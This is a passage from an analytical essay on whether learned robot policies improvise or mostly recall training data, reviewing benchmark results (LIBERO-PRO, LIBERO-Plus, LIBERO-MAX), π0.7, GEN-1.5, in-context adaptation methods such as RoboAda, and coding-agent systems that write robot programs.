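But a search of this kind finds only what the descriptions mention. A scene described as "cleaning the kitchen" may include two seconds in which someone scoops up a bottle cap. Suppose that one scene in 100,000 contains a suitable scoop, which makes about 19 scenes in the whole collection, and that each description has a 5% chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of the 19 descriptions does so is

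0.95¹⁹ ≈ 38%

Similar movements can also be described in different words. Sliding a spatula under a pancake and turning it onto a plate involves much the same contacts as the dustpan response, but a description of it would contain neither "dustpan" nor "block". The search may rank it below a scene of somebody hanging a dustpan on a hook. Comparing the recorded movements of the hands or grippers would catch some of these cases.

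A nearest-neighbour search also always returns a result, however distant, so a person has to decide whether it is close enough to count as a match. Generalist made that decision for its own model after seeing what the robot did.

### A test for improvisation

A better test would define what counts as new before the first trial. People outside the company would choose the tool and the layout, and write down the goal, the time limit and the responses they would count as familiar. They could not simply take problems from a published collection, because later models may have trained on it. *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2024), for example, presents more than 1,600 problems designed to make language models use objects in innovative ways.

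The testers should also include a version in which the obvious response fails. They could cut a slot in the dustpan wide enough for the block to fall through. A robot that recalls how dustpans are used would probably keep scooping, whereas one that fits its response to the object should try something else, such as pushing the block with the edge of the pan. But a robot might also keep scooping because it had not seen the slot, so the testers would need to check separately that it could see it.

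Engineers would test for recall directly by removing similar examples from the training data and retraining the model. They would take out scenes in which someone scoops up an object and tips it into a container, whatever the tool, but leave separate scenes of lifting and of tipping. For comparison, they would train another model with the same number of unrelated scenes removed, since any model may get worse with less data. This also helps with a problem in Sarathy and Scheutz's definition, which assumes that the judge knows what the agent knows. Nobody can extract a list of known actions from a trained network, but engineers can control its training data.

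Retraining a model as large as GEN-1.5 would take months, so a laboratory would probably start with smaller ones. It could also build a tool with a shape that did not exist when the recordings were made. That would be cheaper but less conclusive, because a movement from the recordings may also work with the new tool.

Every trial has to count, including those in which the robot drops the tool or does nothing. For the banana, the dustpan and the paper, Generalist gives no number of trials. The count matters because it allows a comparison with chance, for which Sarathy and Scheutz offer a starting point. Among the agents that their judge considers is a random one, which produces a strategy of length n, written in binary digits, with probability

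2⁻ⁿ

A 20-digit strategy would come up about once in a million attempts. For a robot arm, purely random movement is too weak a baseline because it would hardly ever touch the block. Fremont and colleagues' definition suggests a fairer one, in which a program takes the demonstrated brushing movement as its reference and varies it at random. The hard constraint would be the arm's limits, the soft constraint would keep most variations close to the demonstration, and the limit on repetition would ensure variety.

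Suppose that this baseline, holding the dustpan, gets the block into the bowl in 5% of attempts. If the trained model succeeds in two of twenty attempts, that shows very little, because the baseline would do at least as well about 26% of the time. If the model succeeds in six, the baseline would do at least as well in only about one in 3,000 series of twenty. Both need the same number of attempts per trial, because with fourteen independent attempts at 5% each, random variation has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

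If the model still beats the baseline after engineers remove the scoop-and-tip scenes, retrieval of those scenes cannot explain its success. If its success rate collapses while the comparison model's holds up, it probably depended on them. It may have been recalling the whole response, or the removal may have taken away a part it needed, such as getting a thin edge under an object. Engineers could then restore only the scenes that show this part. If the model succeeded again, it needed the part but not a complete example.

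## How far robot policies go beyond their training

Retraining a large model without certain scenes is expensive, but researchers can change the test scenes instead. If the test scenes look like the training scenes, a policy that has learned to find an object and pick it up gets the same score as one that has only memorised where the gripper went in the demonstrations. If the object starts somewhere else, the first policy should still succeed, while the second will go to the old place.

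### High scores on familiar scenes

This problem affects LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which developers of vision-language-action models most often report results. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO tests a policy on the same tasks it was trained on. The instruction, objects and goal stay the same, and the objects' starting positions change so little that the difference is hard to see. For a harder test, Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' appearance, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the surroundings, or the task itself. They ran 50 attempts per task with three models: the open-source OpenVLA, and π0 and π0.5, two predecessors of Physical Intelligence's π0.7.

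Models that had scored above 90% on the LIBERO benchmark nearly always failed when the positions or the task changed, and in some settings the success rate was 0.0%. In one group of tasks with new positions, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts, but OpenVLA and π0 never did. When Zhou and colleagues moved an object progressively farther from its usual place, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding beyond 0.2 units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4.

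They conclude that the high scores largely reflect "rote memorization", and some of their observations fit this very well. The robot had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. When they removed the bottle, the gripper still closed where it usually stood. When they put a tin of soup there, the robot took the soup. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. In handling the bottle, this policy works much like the fixed movement in the block example.

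However, Zhou and colleagues also attribute the models' relative stability under new colours and rewordings to overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely). If success and failure both count as signs of memorisation, neither can be a test for it. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests that separate the explanations better. A robot that merely replayed a movement would not need its cameras, but when the researchers fed several models black images, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the outside camera and left the one on the robot's wrist, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. Black images are unlike anything in training and might disrupt a policy for that reason alone. Still, the wrist-camera result suggests that these policies do more than replay a movement: they remember roughly where to go and use the close-up view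 to finish.

The written instruction had less effect on what the robot did. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, no instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they named a different object in the same scene, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot often fetched the original object. According to Physical Intelligence, this happens when a robot always does the same thing in a given scene. A model trained on the recordings can then ignore the words, because the image already identifies the task.

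The sceptics about improvisation are largely right about these models, since much of what looks like a response to the scene depends on having seen it before. The results also count against the claim that learned policies cover cases that nobody listed, because a displaced object is about the simplest such case. But engineers had trained these policies for a small set of scenes, so the results may reflect narrow training more than learning in general.

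### What wider training adds

Fei and colleagues also built a benchmark of 10,030 tasks that vary seven factors: camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, object layout, wording, lighting, background and image noise. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the factors and for the whole benchmark.

| Model | Camera viewpoint | Arm's starting pose | Object layout | All seven factors |
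|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8 | 3.5 | 28.5 | 15.6 |
| π0 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, outside camera only | 10.4 | 38.7 | 69.9 | 55.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all task groups | 55.6 | 21.7 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 74.2 | 69.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT after training on changed scenes | 92.8 | 30.3 | 77.6 | 79.5 |

The rise from 15.6% to 69.6% is generalisation in the sense of succeeding in situations outside the training data, but some of it comes from hardware. When the viewpoint is new, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 10.4% of tasks without a wrist camera and 56.4% with one. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its picture changes little when someone moves the outside camera. An engineer decided to mount it there, and a scripted controller would benefit from it too.

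The 79.5% in the last row largely measures performance within the training distribution, because Fei and colleagues had trained that model on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes, generated with the same automated method as the benchmark. After this training, new viewpoints hardly affected the policy's performance. But the training hardly helped with a new starting pose, where the success rate stayed around 30%. Training on many variations therefore does not necessarily teach a policy to handle all of them, and a score on this benchmark means little unless we know whether the policy had trained on such changes.

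Newer policies do better on scenes of this kind. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen policies on the same 8,000 cases, 70% from LIBERO-Plus and 30% from LIBERO-PRO. OpenVLA-OFT completed 64.3%, while π0.5, DM0.5 and MolmoAct2 each completed about 80%. These policies differ in size, training data and settings, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from broader coverage and how much from a better way of learning.

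Most of these tests make one change at a time, which is kinder than a real kitchen. If two changes A and B affected success independently, then

rate with both = (rate with A) · (rate with B) / (rate with neither)

The robot policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97.1% of the original tasks, 59.7% with a new viewpoint and 76.7% with noisy images. If the two changes affected success independently, it would succeed in about 47% with both. When Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes, with 2,000 runs each, the actual rates were consistently lower than those calculated this way.

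Robot policies succeed less often as the scene departs from their training, though the decline is slower for some models than for others, and data or a well-placed camera can extend the range. This pattern fits the view that adaptive machines and scripted automation differ in degree, with no apparent boundary between machines that adapt and machines that don't. It also resembles Chollet's table of stored situations.

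### A change in the middle of a run

In all these tests, the scene changes before the robot starts to move. But someone may slide the block away while the gripper is approaching it. The robot then has to continue from wherever it was when the block moved, possibly while already making the wrong movement.

Zhang and colleagues designed LIBERO-MAX to isolate this situation. They first run a policy to the end and record its actions. They then restart the simulator from the same state, replay the recorded actions until the gripper comes near a chosen object, and make one change. The policy then continues by itself. Because both runs are identical up to the change, a difference in the result cannot come from an unlucky start. They test eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs of runs for each: moving the target, moving the container, shifting the camera, adding noise to the images, changing the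 lighting, changing the scene's colours and textures, adding extra objects, and putting an obstacle in the robot's way.

Every policy did worse after the change, by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. This average hides some movement in both directions. MolmoAct2 completed 6,427 of the 8,000 tasks without a change. With the change, it still completed 5,091 of these and lost 1,336, but it also completed 264 that it had failed before. The change in its success rate is

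(264 − 1,336) / 8,000 = −13.4 percentage points

and the share of its successes that it lost is

1,336 / 6,427 = 20.8%

The share of successes that a change turns into failures is a better measure of fragility than the drop in percentage points. SmolVLA lost fewer percentage points than any other policy, 11.0, but only because it had few successes to lose. It completed 26.1% of the tasks without a change, and the change turned 56.1% of those successes into failures. The table shows the results for six of the fourteen policies, and its last four columns give the loss or gain in percentage points for each family of changes.

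| Policy | Success without a change (%) | Success with a change (%) | Target or container moves | Camera shift or image noise | Lighting, textures, extra objects | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3 | 66.9 | −26.6 | −19.3 | −4.6 | −1.8 |
| π0.5 | 79.7 | 65.7 | −24.2 | −23.1 | −4.2 | −4.2 |
| HiMem-WAM | 73.0 | 57.7 | −39.8 | −13.3 | −4.3 | −3.3 |
| DiT4DiT | 65.1 | 39.4 | −26.6 | −49.7 | −16.2 | −4.5 |
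| X-VLA | 62.6 | 37.7 | −52.4 | −43.0 | −1.2 | −5.1 |
| SmolVLA | 26.1 | 15.0 | −21.2 | −16.6 | −3.3 | −2.7 |

HiMem-WAM and DiT4DiT are world-action models, which connect their choice of actions to a prediction of what will happen next. The five models of this type were not consistently better or worse than the others, although one might expect prediction to help when the world changes.

A robot that replays a fixed movement would be unaffected by a shifted camera, noisy images or new lighting, because it uses no visual input, but it would fail whenever the target moved more than slightly. The table's average over all eight changes is therefore a poor measure of how well a policy adapts to events. The column for a moving target or container is more informative, and a moving target was the most damaging change for eleven of the fourteen policies. If π0.5's usual success rate in those cases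 was close to its overall 79.7%, it still completed about 55% of them after the move. By the same estimate, X-VLA completed only about 10%.

π0.5 clearly responds to a moved object in many runs, so "rote memorization" is not a fair description of it as a whole. But a feedback controller with a reliable measurement of the object's position would routinely follow the object. The learned policies of 2026 are still less reliable at this than a design from the 1940s, although they work from raw camera images and can do far more once they reach the object.

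### Why looking more often does not close the gap

Delay is an obvious explanation for the failures. Most of these policies predict a series of actions at once and carry out several of them before taking in a new image. If the block moves in the meantime, the robot finishes the old actions first. Zhang and colleagues recorded this for six of the policies, and the robot carried out an average of 2 to 7.5 outdated actions, depending on the policy, before taking in a new image.

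Delay explains at most part of the loss, which did not shrink towards zero when the robot looked more often. Zhang and colleagues tested four policies on 800 pairs, varying the number of actions between looks from 2 to 16. At all 18 settings, success was between 11.1 and 23.0 points lower with a change than without one. In some cases, looking more often reduced success. After a change, X-VLA completed 10.8% of the tasks when it looked after every second action, and 39.2% when it looked after every sixteenth.

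A feedback controller's formula covers every position, so the only thing it can lack is up-to-date information. A learned policy may have the new image and still produce the wrong action if its training included little that resembles the new situation. The robot can also waver between two ways of approaching an object, because the policy learned to produce stretches of coherent movement and may start a new stretch each time it looks. This may be why the Toronto student's robot navigated far better when it carried out fifty actions before looking again.

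In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues separated the difficulty of a new camera view from the difficulty of switching to it mid-task. They shifted the camera either before the start or halfway through the same 1,000 tasks. X-VLA's success rate fell from 68.2% to 1.3% when the new view was there from the start, and to 12.4% when it appeared midway. The rate for π0.5 fell from 79.5% to 51.3% and 55.3% respectively. Most of the loss therefore comes from the unfamiliar view, and the progress a robot makes before the shift helps. Yet in 84 cases across three policies, the robot succeeded with either view from the start and failed only when the view changed midway. In 13 of these, it had carried out no outdated actions after the shift, so neither delay nor the new view alone can explain the failure.

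Ordinary engineering can recover part of the loss. For 300 tasks with image noise, Zhang and colleagues added a step that checks each image and cleans it if necessary before X-VLA receives it. The success rate rose from 40.7% to 47.7%, recovering about a quarter of the loss without any change to the policy itself. In Zadeh's terms, they enlarged the family of conditions under which the system performs acceptably. They could have done the same for a written controller that relies on a camera.

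### New tasks from known skills

The strongest claim that a robot policy goes beyond its training is that it can perform whole tasks it was not trained on. If the training covers 20 actions and 30 objects, there are 600 possible combinations, of which the recordings may contain 100. A policy that has stored combinations can perform those 100, whereas one that has learned the actions and objects separately can also attempt the other 500. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. Zhou and colleagues found no sign of it in the models they tested. A policy could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

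Physical Intelligence reports the first signs of compositional generalisation in π0.7. The model trains on recordings from many robots and from people, including failed attempts, each labelled for speed, quality and mistakes. The labels let engineers train on bad examples and then ask for top quality and no mistakes when the robot works. A second network can also generate an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which π0.7 receives along with the instruction. The company reports success rates that are often above 90% for tasks in the training data, and 60% to 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

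The most detailed test involved folding a T-shirt. Physical Intelligence had collected folding data on a small two-armed robot but none on a larger industrial one. On the larger robot, π0.7 folded the shirt in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with that robot, controlled it remotely and succeeded in 80.6%. The operators made 30 attempts, and no whole number of successes gives 80.6%, since 24 would give 80.0% and 25 would give 83.3%. The paper does not state the number of attempts for π0.7. With 24 successes in 30, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 61% and 92%, so the test shows that the robot and the operators had similar success rates but does not establish that they were equal.

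In the folding demonstrations, people approached the cloth with the small robot's gripper tilted, but π0.7 held the larger robot's gripper vertically, which suits its longer and heavier arms. The company calls this an emergent strategy. However, the training data includes other tasks on the larger robot, and π0.7 may have learned from them how such arms usually grasp things. If so, it combined a way of grasping from one set of recordings with a goal from another, which is still compositional generalisation.

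In the other showcase, π0.7 had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. When Physical Intelligence gave it only that instruction, the robot made some false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person planned the steps and gave it instructions such as "open the air fryer", leaving π0.7 to produce the movements. The company then trained a higher-level model on these instructions, and the robot could do the task alone about as well as with a coach. The company measures such tasks by progress, with one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer, so a robot that never closed the fryer could still score 75%.

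Two other experiments test memorisation more directly. In the training data, robots always put rubbish in the rubbish bin and dishes in a tub. When testers asked for the reverse, π0.7 followed the instruction much better than its predecessors had. By contrast, the models Fei and colleagues observed fetched the same object regardless of the instruction. In a second reversed task, moving food from a microwave to a fridge, the robot needed the generated pictures to succeed, so some of the flexibility came from a network that had learned from images on the web.

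The company also retrained one version of π0.7 without the most varied 20% of its robot data and, for comparison, another without a random 20%. Only removing the most varied data seriously hurt performance on new short tasks, which shows that variety matters. The random cut provides the matched control that a test for recall needs, but the engineers removed varied scenes in general, not those that resembled the test. The result therefore doesn't show whether the varied data supplied parts of the new behaviour or close precedents for all of it.

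Physical Intelligence accepts that π0.7 may be "remixing" skills from elsewhere in its data, and argues that this is the essence of compositional generalisation. The musical definitions of improvisation would also allow remixing. π0.7 supports the view that learned behaviour is new better than anything in the LIBERO tests does. Defenders of a difference in degree can answer that planning programs have long combined known actions into sequences that no programmer wrote. But somebody had to define every action in those programs and the conditions for using it, whereas π0.7 learned its skills from recordings.

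### One demonstration and what lies beyond it

If a policy can't do a new task, a demonstration may supply what it lacks. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, tested how well π0.5 could adapt to a task given a single demonstration. On ten long LIBERO tasks, the pretrained model never succeeded. After fine-tuning on one demonstration per task, it succeeded in 33.5% of attempts. They then froze this policy and added a small network that edits each action it proposes. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, with success or failure as the only signal, and the average success rate rose to 91.2%. On three tasks in a second simulator, RoboCasa, the average rose from 22.2% to 89.3%. The 89.3% average excludes a fourth task, in which every method failed every time. Including it would lower the average to 67%.

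Pretraining helped. A policy without it never succeeded, even though it received the same demonstration and the exact state of the simulated scene. Kowshik and colleagues observed that the pretrained π0.5 usually went to the right objects in the right order after one demonstration, but failed at details such as the grip. This supports the idea that broad training produces something more general than a set of ready-made movements.

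Practice also led to actions that π0.5 did not have before. Kowshik and colleagues compared samples of the actions that different methods produced at a critical moment in one task. Two simpler methods, which imitate the policy's own successes or steer its choices, stayed very close to what the fine-tuned policy would have done, and failed. The edited action lay far outside that range and succeeded. As the sceptics would expect, optimisation discovered this new action over many practice runs rather than during a single attempt.

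The robot's new competence did not extend far beyond its training. When Kowshik and colleagues swapped the starting positions of two objects, the average success rate on five tasks fell from 88.7% to 0%. When they replaced an object with one of a different shape, it fell from 92.5% to 29.0% on four tasks. The effect of a new shape depended heavily on whether the old grasp still worked. The robot still succeeded in 90.7% of attempts with a differently shaped bowl, but hardly ever with a different soup container. The researchers conclude that practice makes a demonstrated behaviour more reliable in similar situations, but that learning qualitatively new behaviours "remains substantially harder".

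That explanation fits the changed shapes better than the exchanged positions. Two objects that trade places can still be gripped as before, so the robot needs no new skill and only has to find each object in its new position. Its total failure resembles the earlier case in which the gripper closed where the salad dressing used to be. A single demonstration may well encourage this because, like the recording in the block example, it leaves unclear whether the robot should reach for the object or the place. When Kowshik and colleagues gradually widened the range of starting positions during practice, the policy became almost as robust to large displacements as one fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations.

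They also tried the method on a real two-armed robot, with 15 attempts per measurement. After about six hours of practice, the success rate rose from 27% to 80% on one task and from 40% to 67% on another. The second gain is four more successes and could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the tasks in the study involve picking things up and putting them down, which π0.5 had probably seen very often in pretraining. One demonstration might achieve much less with assembly or tool use.

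### Simulators and company laboratories

LIBERO-MAX needs to restart the world from exactly the same state and change one thing, which only a simulator can do. But the simulator's images are artificial, and its physics of contact is simplified. The four tests are also not fully independent. LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus both modify LIBERO's tasks, LIBERO-MAX takes its cases from those two, and Kowshik and colleagues did most of their experiments on LIBERO, so a peculiarity of the original benchmark could affect all four.

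Fine-tuning may be one such peculiarity. Models trained mostly on data from real robots usually need it before they can do anything in LIBERO's scenes, and it may narrow what they do. Generalist noticed that GEN-1.5 improvised more, as with the dustpan, when engineers had fine-tuned it less. If the same holds for other models, tests after heavy fine-tuning underestimate what broad pretraining can do. None of the benchmarks includes a written controller, so they cannot show whether one would have performed better under the same changes and with the same camera images.

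Physical Intelligence tests real robots on real shirts, but under conditions the company sets, as Clubic noted. Outsiders have tested only one of its models, π0.5, on both LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-MAX, and neither benchmark covers π0.7.

A laboratory could bring the two kinds of evidence closer together by moving an object during a randomly chosen half of a real robot's runs. It could not replay identical actions, so it would need more runs to average out chance differences. To detect a fall in success rate from 80% to 66%, about the size of π0.5's loss in the simulator, it would need roughly 150 runs with the object moved and 150 without. At five minutes per run, this would take one robot 25 hours.

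## Whether a trained system can learn new behaviour in use

Kowshik and colleagues improved their robot by changing a small network's weights over many practice runs. Most robots are deployed with frozen weights, yet GEN-1.5 can attempt a task that someone has just shown it. A system with frozen weights has to store what it learns somewhere else, which may be the recent history in the network's input or a program that a model writes and saves.

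### Learning from the history

Suppose that a robot has to pick up unfamiliar objects, and that there are four ways to grip each one. For any given object one grip is right and holds in 80% of attempts, while the other three hold in 10%. Grip 1 was right for 40% of the objects in training, grip 2 for 30%, grip 3 for 20% and grip 4 for 10%. The weights cannot store the answer for an object that the robot has never met, but each attempt gives some evidence about it. Bayes' rule tells us how much:

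new belief in k = old belief in k · P(outcome | k) / P(outcome)

The belief in k is the probability that grip k is the right one, and P(outcome | k) is how probable the observed outcome would be if it were. P(outcome) is the average of that probability over all four grips, weighted by the old beliefs. If grip 1 fails, the belief in it falls from 40% to

0.4 · 0.2 / (0.4 · 0.2 + 0.6 · 0.9) ≈ 13%

The belief in grip 2 rises to about 44%, so the robot should try grip 2 next. The table continues the example for a robot that fails on every attempt.

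| | Grip 1 | Grip 2 | Grip 3 | Grip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first attempt | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| After grip 1 fails | 13% | 44% | 29% | 15% |
| After grip 2 fails as well | 20% | 15% | 44% | 22% |
| After grip 3 fails as well | 30% | 22% | 15% | 33% |
| After grip 4 fails as well | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

A robot that always picks the most probable grip tries all four grips and then starts again, although nobody gave it a rule against repeating a failed one.

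Training can produce this behaviour without anyone programming Bayes' rule. Suppose the score counts success within two attempts. A policy that always uses grip 1 succeeds with about 50% of objects, and one that switches to grip 2 after a failure succeeds with about 63%. Reinforcement learning therefore favours weights that make the second action depend on the first outcome. After engineers freeze those weights, the policy is a fixed function of its input history, but the robot still adjusts to each new object because that history includes the outcome of the first attempt.

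Imitation can have the same effect. A network that predicts a person's next movement does not know for certain which task the person is doing, so its best prediction is an average over the possible tasks:

P(next action | history) = Σₖ (belief in task k, given the history) · P(next action | history, k)

To lower its prediction error, the network has to behave roughly as if it kept track of such beliefs, whatever it computes inside.

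Bayes' rule also limits what the robot can learn. It multiplies old beliefs, so a belief that starts at zero stays at zero. If the robot can lift an object only by spreading its fingers inside it, and its training never included that grip, failures with the other four grips will not lead the robot to try it. An ideal learner of this kind identifies its present situation from among those it can represent. It can still produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated if the network has learned actions and objects separately and can combine them.

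### Training across many tasks

Researchers call the reinforcement learning version meta-reinforcement learning, because one learning process produces another. In an early example, RL², Duan and colleagues (2016) used a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from one step to the next, and kept that state between attempts at the same task. Reinforcement learning slowly set the network's weights over many tasks, while changes in the internal state let it learn quickly within each one. On simple gambling problems, the network performed nearly as well as methods that mathematicians had designed for them. In 2023, DeepMind's AdA applied the idea to a vast collection of simulated three-dimensional tasks with hidden rules. On new tasks from this collection, the agent improved within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did.

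Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation*, did something similar with real robots, using imitation instead of rewards. A low-level controller converts a policy's commands into motor forces, and the camera cannot show whether that controller is stiff or soft. This matters because a robot with a soft controller can press a USB plug against the port and search sideways for the opening, but with a stiff one the plug would jam, so the robot has to line it up first. Yang and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations with many controllers, and gave it recorded examples of commands and the movements that followed. It succeeded in 50% of attempts with types of controller it had not been trained on.

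The frozen network therefore changes its strategy as well as the size of its movements. But people had demonstrated how to work with both stiff and soft controllers, though not always on the same task. The network also processes the examples only once, before the run starts, so it doesn't learn from its mistakes during the run.

### Beliefs about a changed body

Engineers can also write the beliefs into the system. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for hidden changes in a robot, such as the worn motor in the block example. With that motor, an ordinary frozen policy fails on every attempt. RoboAda keeps the policy's plan and corrects the commands that carry it out. After each short series of actions, a network trained on the unchanged robot estimates which command would have produced the observed movement. If the command was to move ten centimetres and the arm moved five,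 the estimate is five.

RoboAda then compares three hypotheses for each direction of movement: nothing has changed, the robot scales and shifts every command, or its response depends on the situation, as when a heavy load affects movement only after the robot grasps it. RoboAda tests each hypothesis's prediction of a movement before using that movement to refine the hypothesis, and gives more weight to hypotheses that predict well.

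The weighting is more cautious than Bayes' rule. RoboAda raises each probability to the power of 0.25 and lets older evidence fade by 40% per series. Suppose that every series is 16 times as probable if the motor is worn as if nothing has changed. After ten series, Bayes' rule would put the odds at about a trillion to one. In RoboAda a single series counts for only 16^0.25, or two to one, and because the fading contributions 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … add up to 2.5, the odds never exceed

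2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

This lets RoboAda revise its estimate quickly if the load comes off again.

In simulation, with five frozen policies and eleven kinds of physical change, RoboAda raised average success from 27.8% to 62.9%. Weighing several hypotheses matters most when the disturbances are random. Under random disturbances, one policy succeeded 58.9% of the time without correction and 62.8% with RoboAda. When the researchers used a single hypothesis, its success fell to between 31.2% and 50.9%, because the corrections then reacted to noise.

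Zhang and colleagues trace the method to multiple-model adaptive control, which engineers had applied to the F-8C aircraft by 1977. Like the early adaptive controllers, RoboAda searches within a range that people set. It makes old behaviour work in a changed body, but the behaviour itself comes from the policy.

### Reminding or teaching

GEN-1.5 is more surprising than these systems because nobody trained it to learn from a demonstration. Generalist used no meta-learning procedure and offers only hypotheses about why the ability appeared. One is that physical work is repetitive. Somebody who has folded three shirts will probably fold a fourth, so a network predicts movements better if it continues the pattern in its input. That would fit the averaging formula, since the earlier shirts indicate the task. But when engineers insert a demonstration, the input jumps from the recording to the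 robot's present view, and the training recordings contained no such jumps.

Generalist reports average success rates of 59% with one demonstration and 83% after ten weight updates, across ten short tasks that included opening zips and jars and taking money out of a wallet. In a more extreme test, a single update on one minute of data gave a success rate of 66.5% on one task. Sometimes a demonstration in the input worked better than one to five updates on the same data. Generalist does not say how many attempts these figures are based on, but if they hold up, putting an example in the input and slightly changing the weights have similar effects.

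This fits Generalist's comparison of such brief training to a reminder. The company notes that ten updates change the weights by less than 0.15%, and takes this as a sign that the updates rearrange existing knowledge. But small changes can add up, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. If one unit in a network adds up 10,000 contributions of size 1, half of them positive and half negative on average, they largely cancel and the typical sum is about 100. If training then shifts every contribution by 0.15% of its size in the same direction, the sum changes by 15, and the network has many layers of such units.

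An estimate of the information involved supports the remark better. Picking one skill out of a million takes about twenty yes-or-no answers, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A few seconds of video and movement contain far more information than that, so one demonstration could easily identify a skill the network already has, but it could hardly supply the forces, timing and corrections for a skill the network lacks. In another of Generalist's examples, the input contained two separate demonstrations, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot did both in a row, with repositioning and regrasping that appeared in neither recording and so must have come from pretraining.

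"Learning a new task" can mean that the robot does something its users have never asked it to do, or that the network gains an ability it did not have. GEN-1.5's results are evidence of the first. Generalist did not build the ten tasks into the pretraining data, but it also chose them without regard to what the data contained. The data may therefore already include similar actions, since people often open jars and zips in homes and workplaces.

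### Models that write the robot's program

New behaviour can be stored in a program outside the robot policy, and the program remains in a file after a demonstration has left the input. In *RoboArchitect*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept a robot policy frozen and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite the code around it. The initial code passes the policy's actions straight to the robot. Claude then examines recordings of failed runs and revises the code, for at most five rounds, and the system keeps a revision only if it improves results in practice runs. In tests, all of them in simulation, average success rose from 9.7% to 43.3% on scenes not used for practice, and from 12.7% to 40.2% on unseen tasks, though one benchmark in these averages gives partial credit.

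Some revisions correct the kind of memorisation that Zhou and colleagues found. One policy closed the gripper on a frying pan because the pan stood where the moka pot had been in training. The new code located the moka pot and moved the gripper to it before the policy took over to grasp. In other cases the code replaced the policy altogether. On a robot it had not been tuned for, X-VLA output a command to keep the gripper fully open at every step, so the coding model wrote a complete controller. The controller succeeded in 87.5% of unseen scenes, compared with 70.8% for a version of X-VLA fine-tuned on that benchmark, but the fine-tuned version did better on unseen tasks. A shared program added around policies that already suited their robots raised average success only from 45.9% to 47.0%.

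Most of the programs also learn as they run. One of them records how far down the gripper closed on an object and whether the object lifted. Closing at 18% of a carrot's height lifted nothing, while closing at 45% lifted both a carrot and an aubergine. The program stores depths as fractions of an object's height, so it can apply them to objects of other sizes. Its memory is empty at the start of every evaluation and fills with results from the robot's own attempts. Engineers have built small adaptive controllers like this for decades, though a model wrote this one.

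*World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboScript, a system that stores most of what it learns in plain text. It first writes reusable skills in code. For each task, a language model then studies one demonstration, rehearses in a simulator, and revises a document called the Task Memory after failures. The document describes actions relative to objects, for example "approach the handle from the left and grasp at its midpoint". An automatic check rejects coordinates, so the model cannot simply record where the objects were. The researchers then freeze the document and test the system on new scenes.

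RoboScript succeeded in 83.4% of attempts at 50 simulated two-armed tasks, compared with 61.7% for the best trained policy, 4D-WAM, which had 50 demonstrations per task. Nearly all of the difference comes from scenes with random textures, lighting, table heights and extra objects, where RoboScript succeeded in 83.2% of attempts and 4D-WAM in 41.8%. On ordinary scenes, RoboScript succeeded in 83.6% and 4D-WAM in 81.5%. Fang and colleagues excluded policies that had trained on the altered scenes. The comparison therefore shows that written instructions lose less performance than narrowly trained weights when a scene's appearance changes, but it does not show how a more broadly trained policy would compare.

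The 83.4% alone does not show how much the system learned from the demonstration and rehearsal. On a subset of ten tasks, Fang and colleagues compared the full method with versions that lacked one or both.

| What the model had for the task | Success |
|---|---|
| The instruction only | 68.0% |
| A memory written from the demonstration, without rehearsal | 69.0% |
| A memory from the demonstration and rehearsal | 78.5% |

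Most of the ability was already in the language model and the skills it had written earlier. The demonstration alone added almost nothing, and adding rehearsal raised the score by about ten points. But rehearsal without a demonstration gave 56.5%, worse than no rehearsal. The demonstration seems to give rehearsal a starting point that keeps it on track.

In simulation, RoboScript still calls the language model about 55 times per episode. For a test on a real two-armed robot, the researchers used the memory to plan the whole sequence of actions beforehand, and the robot carried it out without replanning. It succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts at four tasks.

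### Practice on real robots

In *PyRUA-REAL*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) let coding agents practise on two real robot arms. One agent chooses the experiments, and another writes the code, runs it and diagnoses the failures. For seven of eight tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a towel, the agents produced programs that use cameras and recovery routines but never call a language model. The first complete success took between 1.5 and 45 hours. The finished program stacks and unstacks five blocks in about three minutes, whereas a system that writes code during the task needs 13.7 minutes, including 10.6 spent waiting for the model.

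The reported average success rate of 91.1% over the eight tasks pools attempts from successive versions of the code, so it does not measure the reliability of any finished program. Wang and colleagues also report 84.4% for frozen programs on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with five groups of tasks. That figure is inconsistent with the scores they give for three of the groups (74.00%, 56.00% and 41.17%), because even with perfect scores in the other two, the average could not exceed 74.2%.

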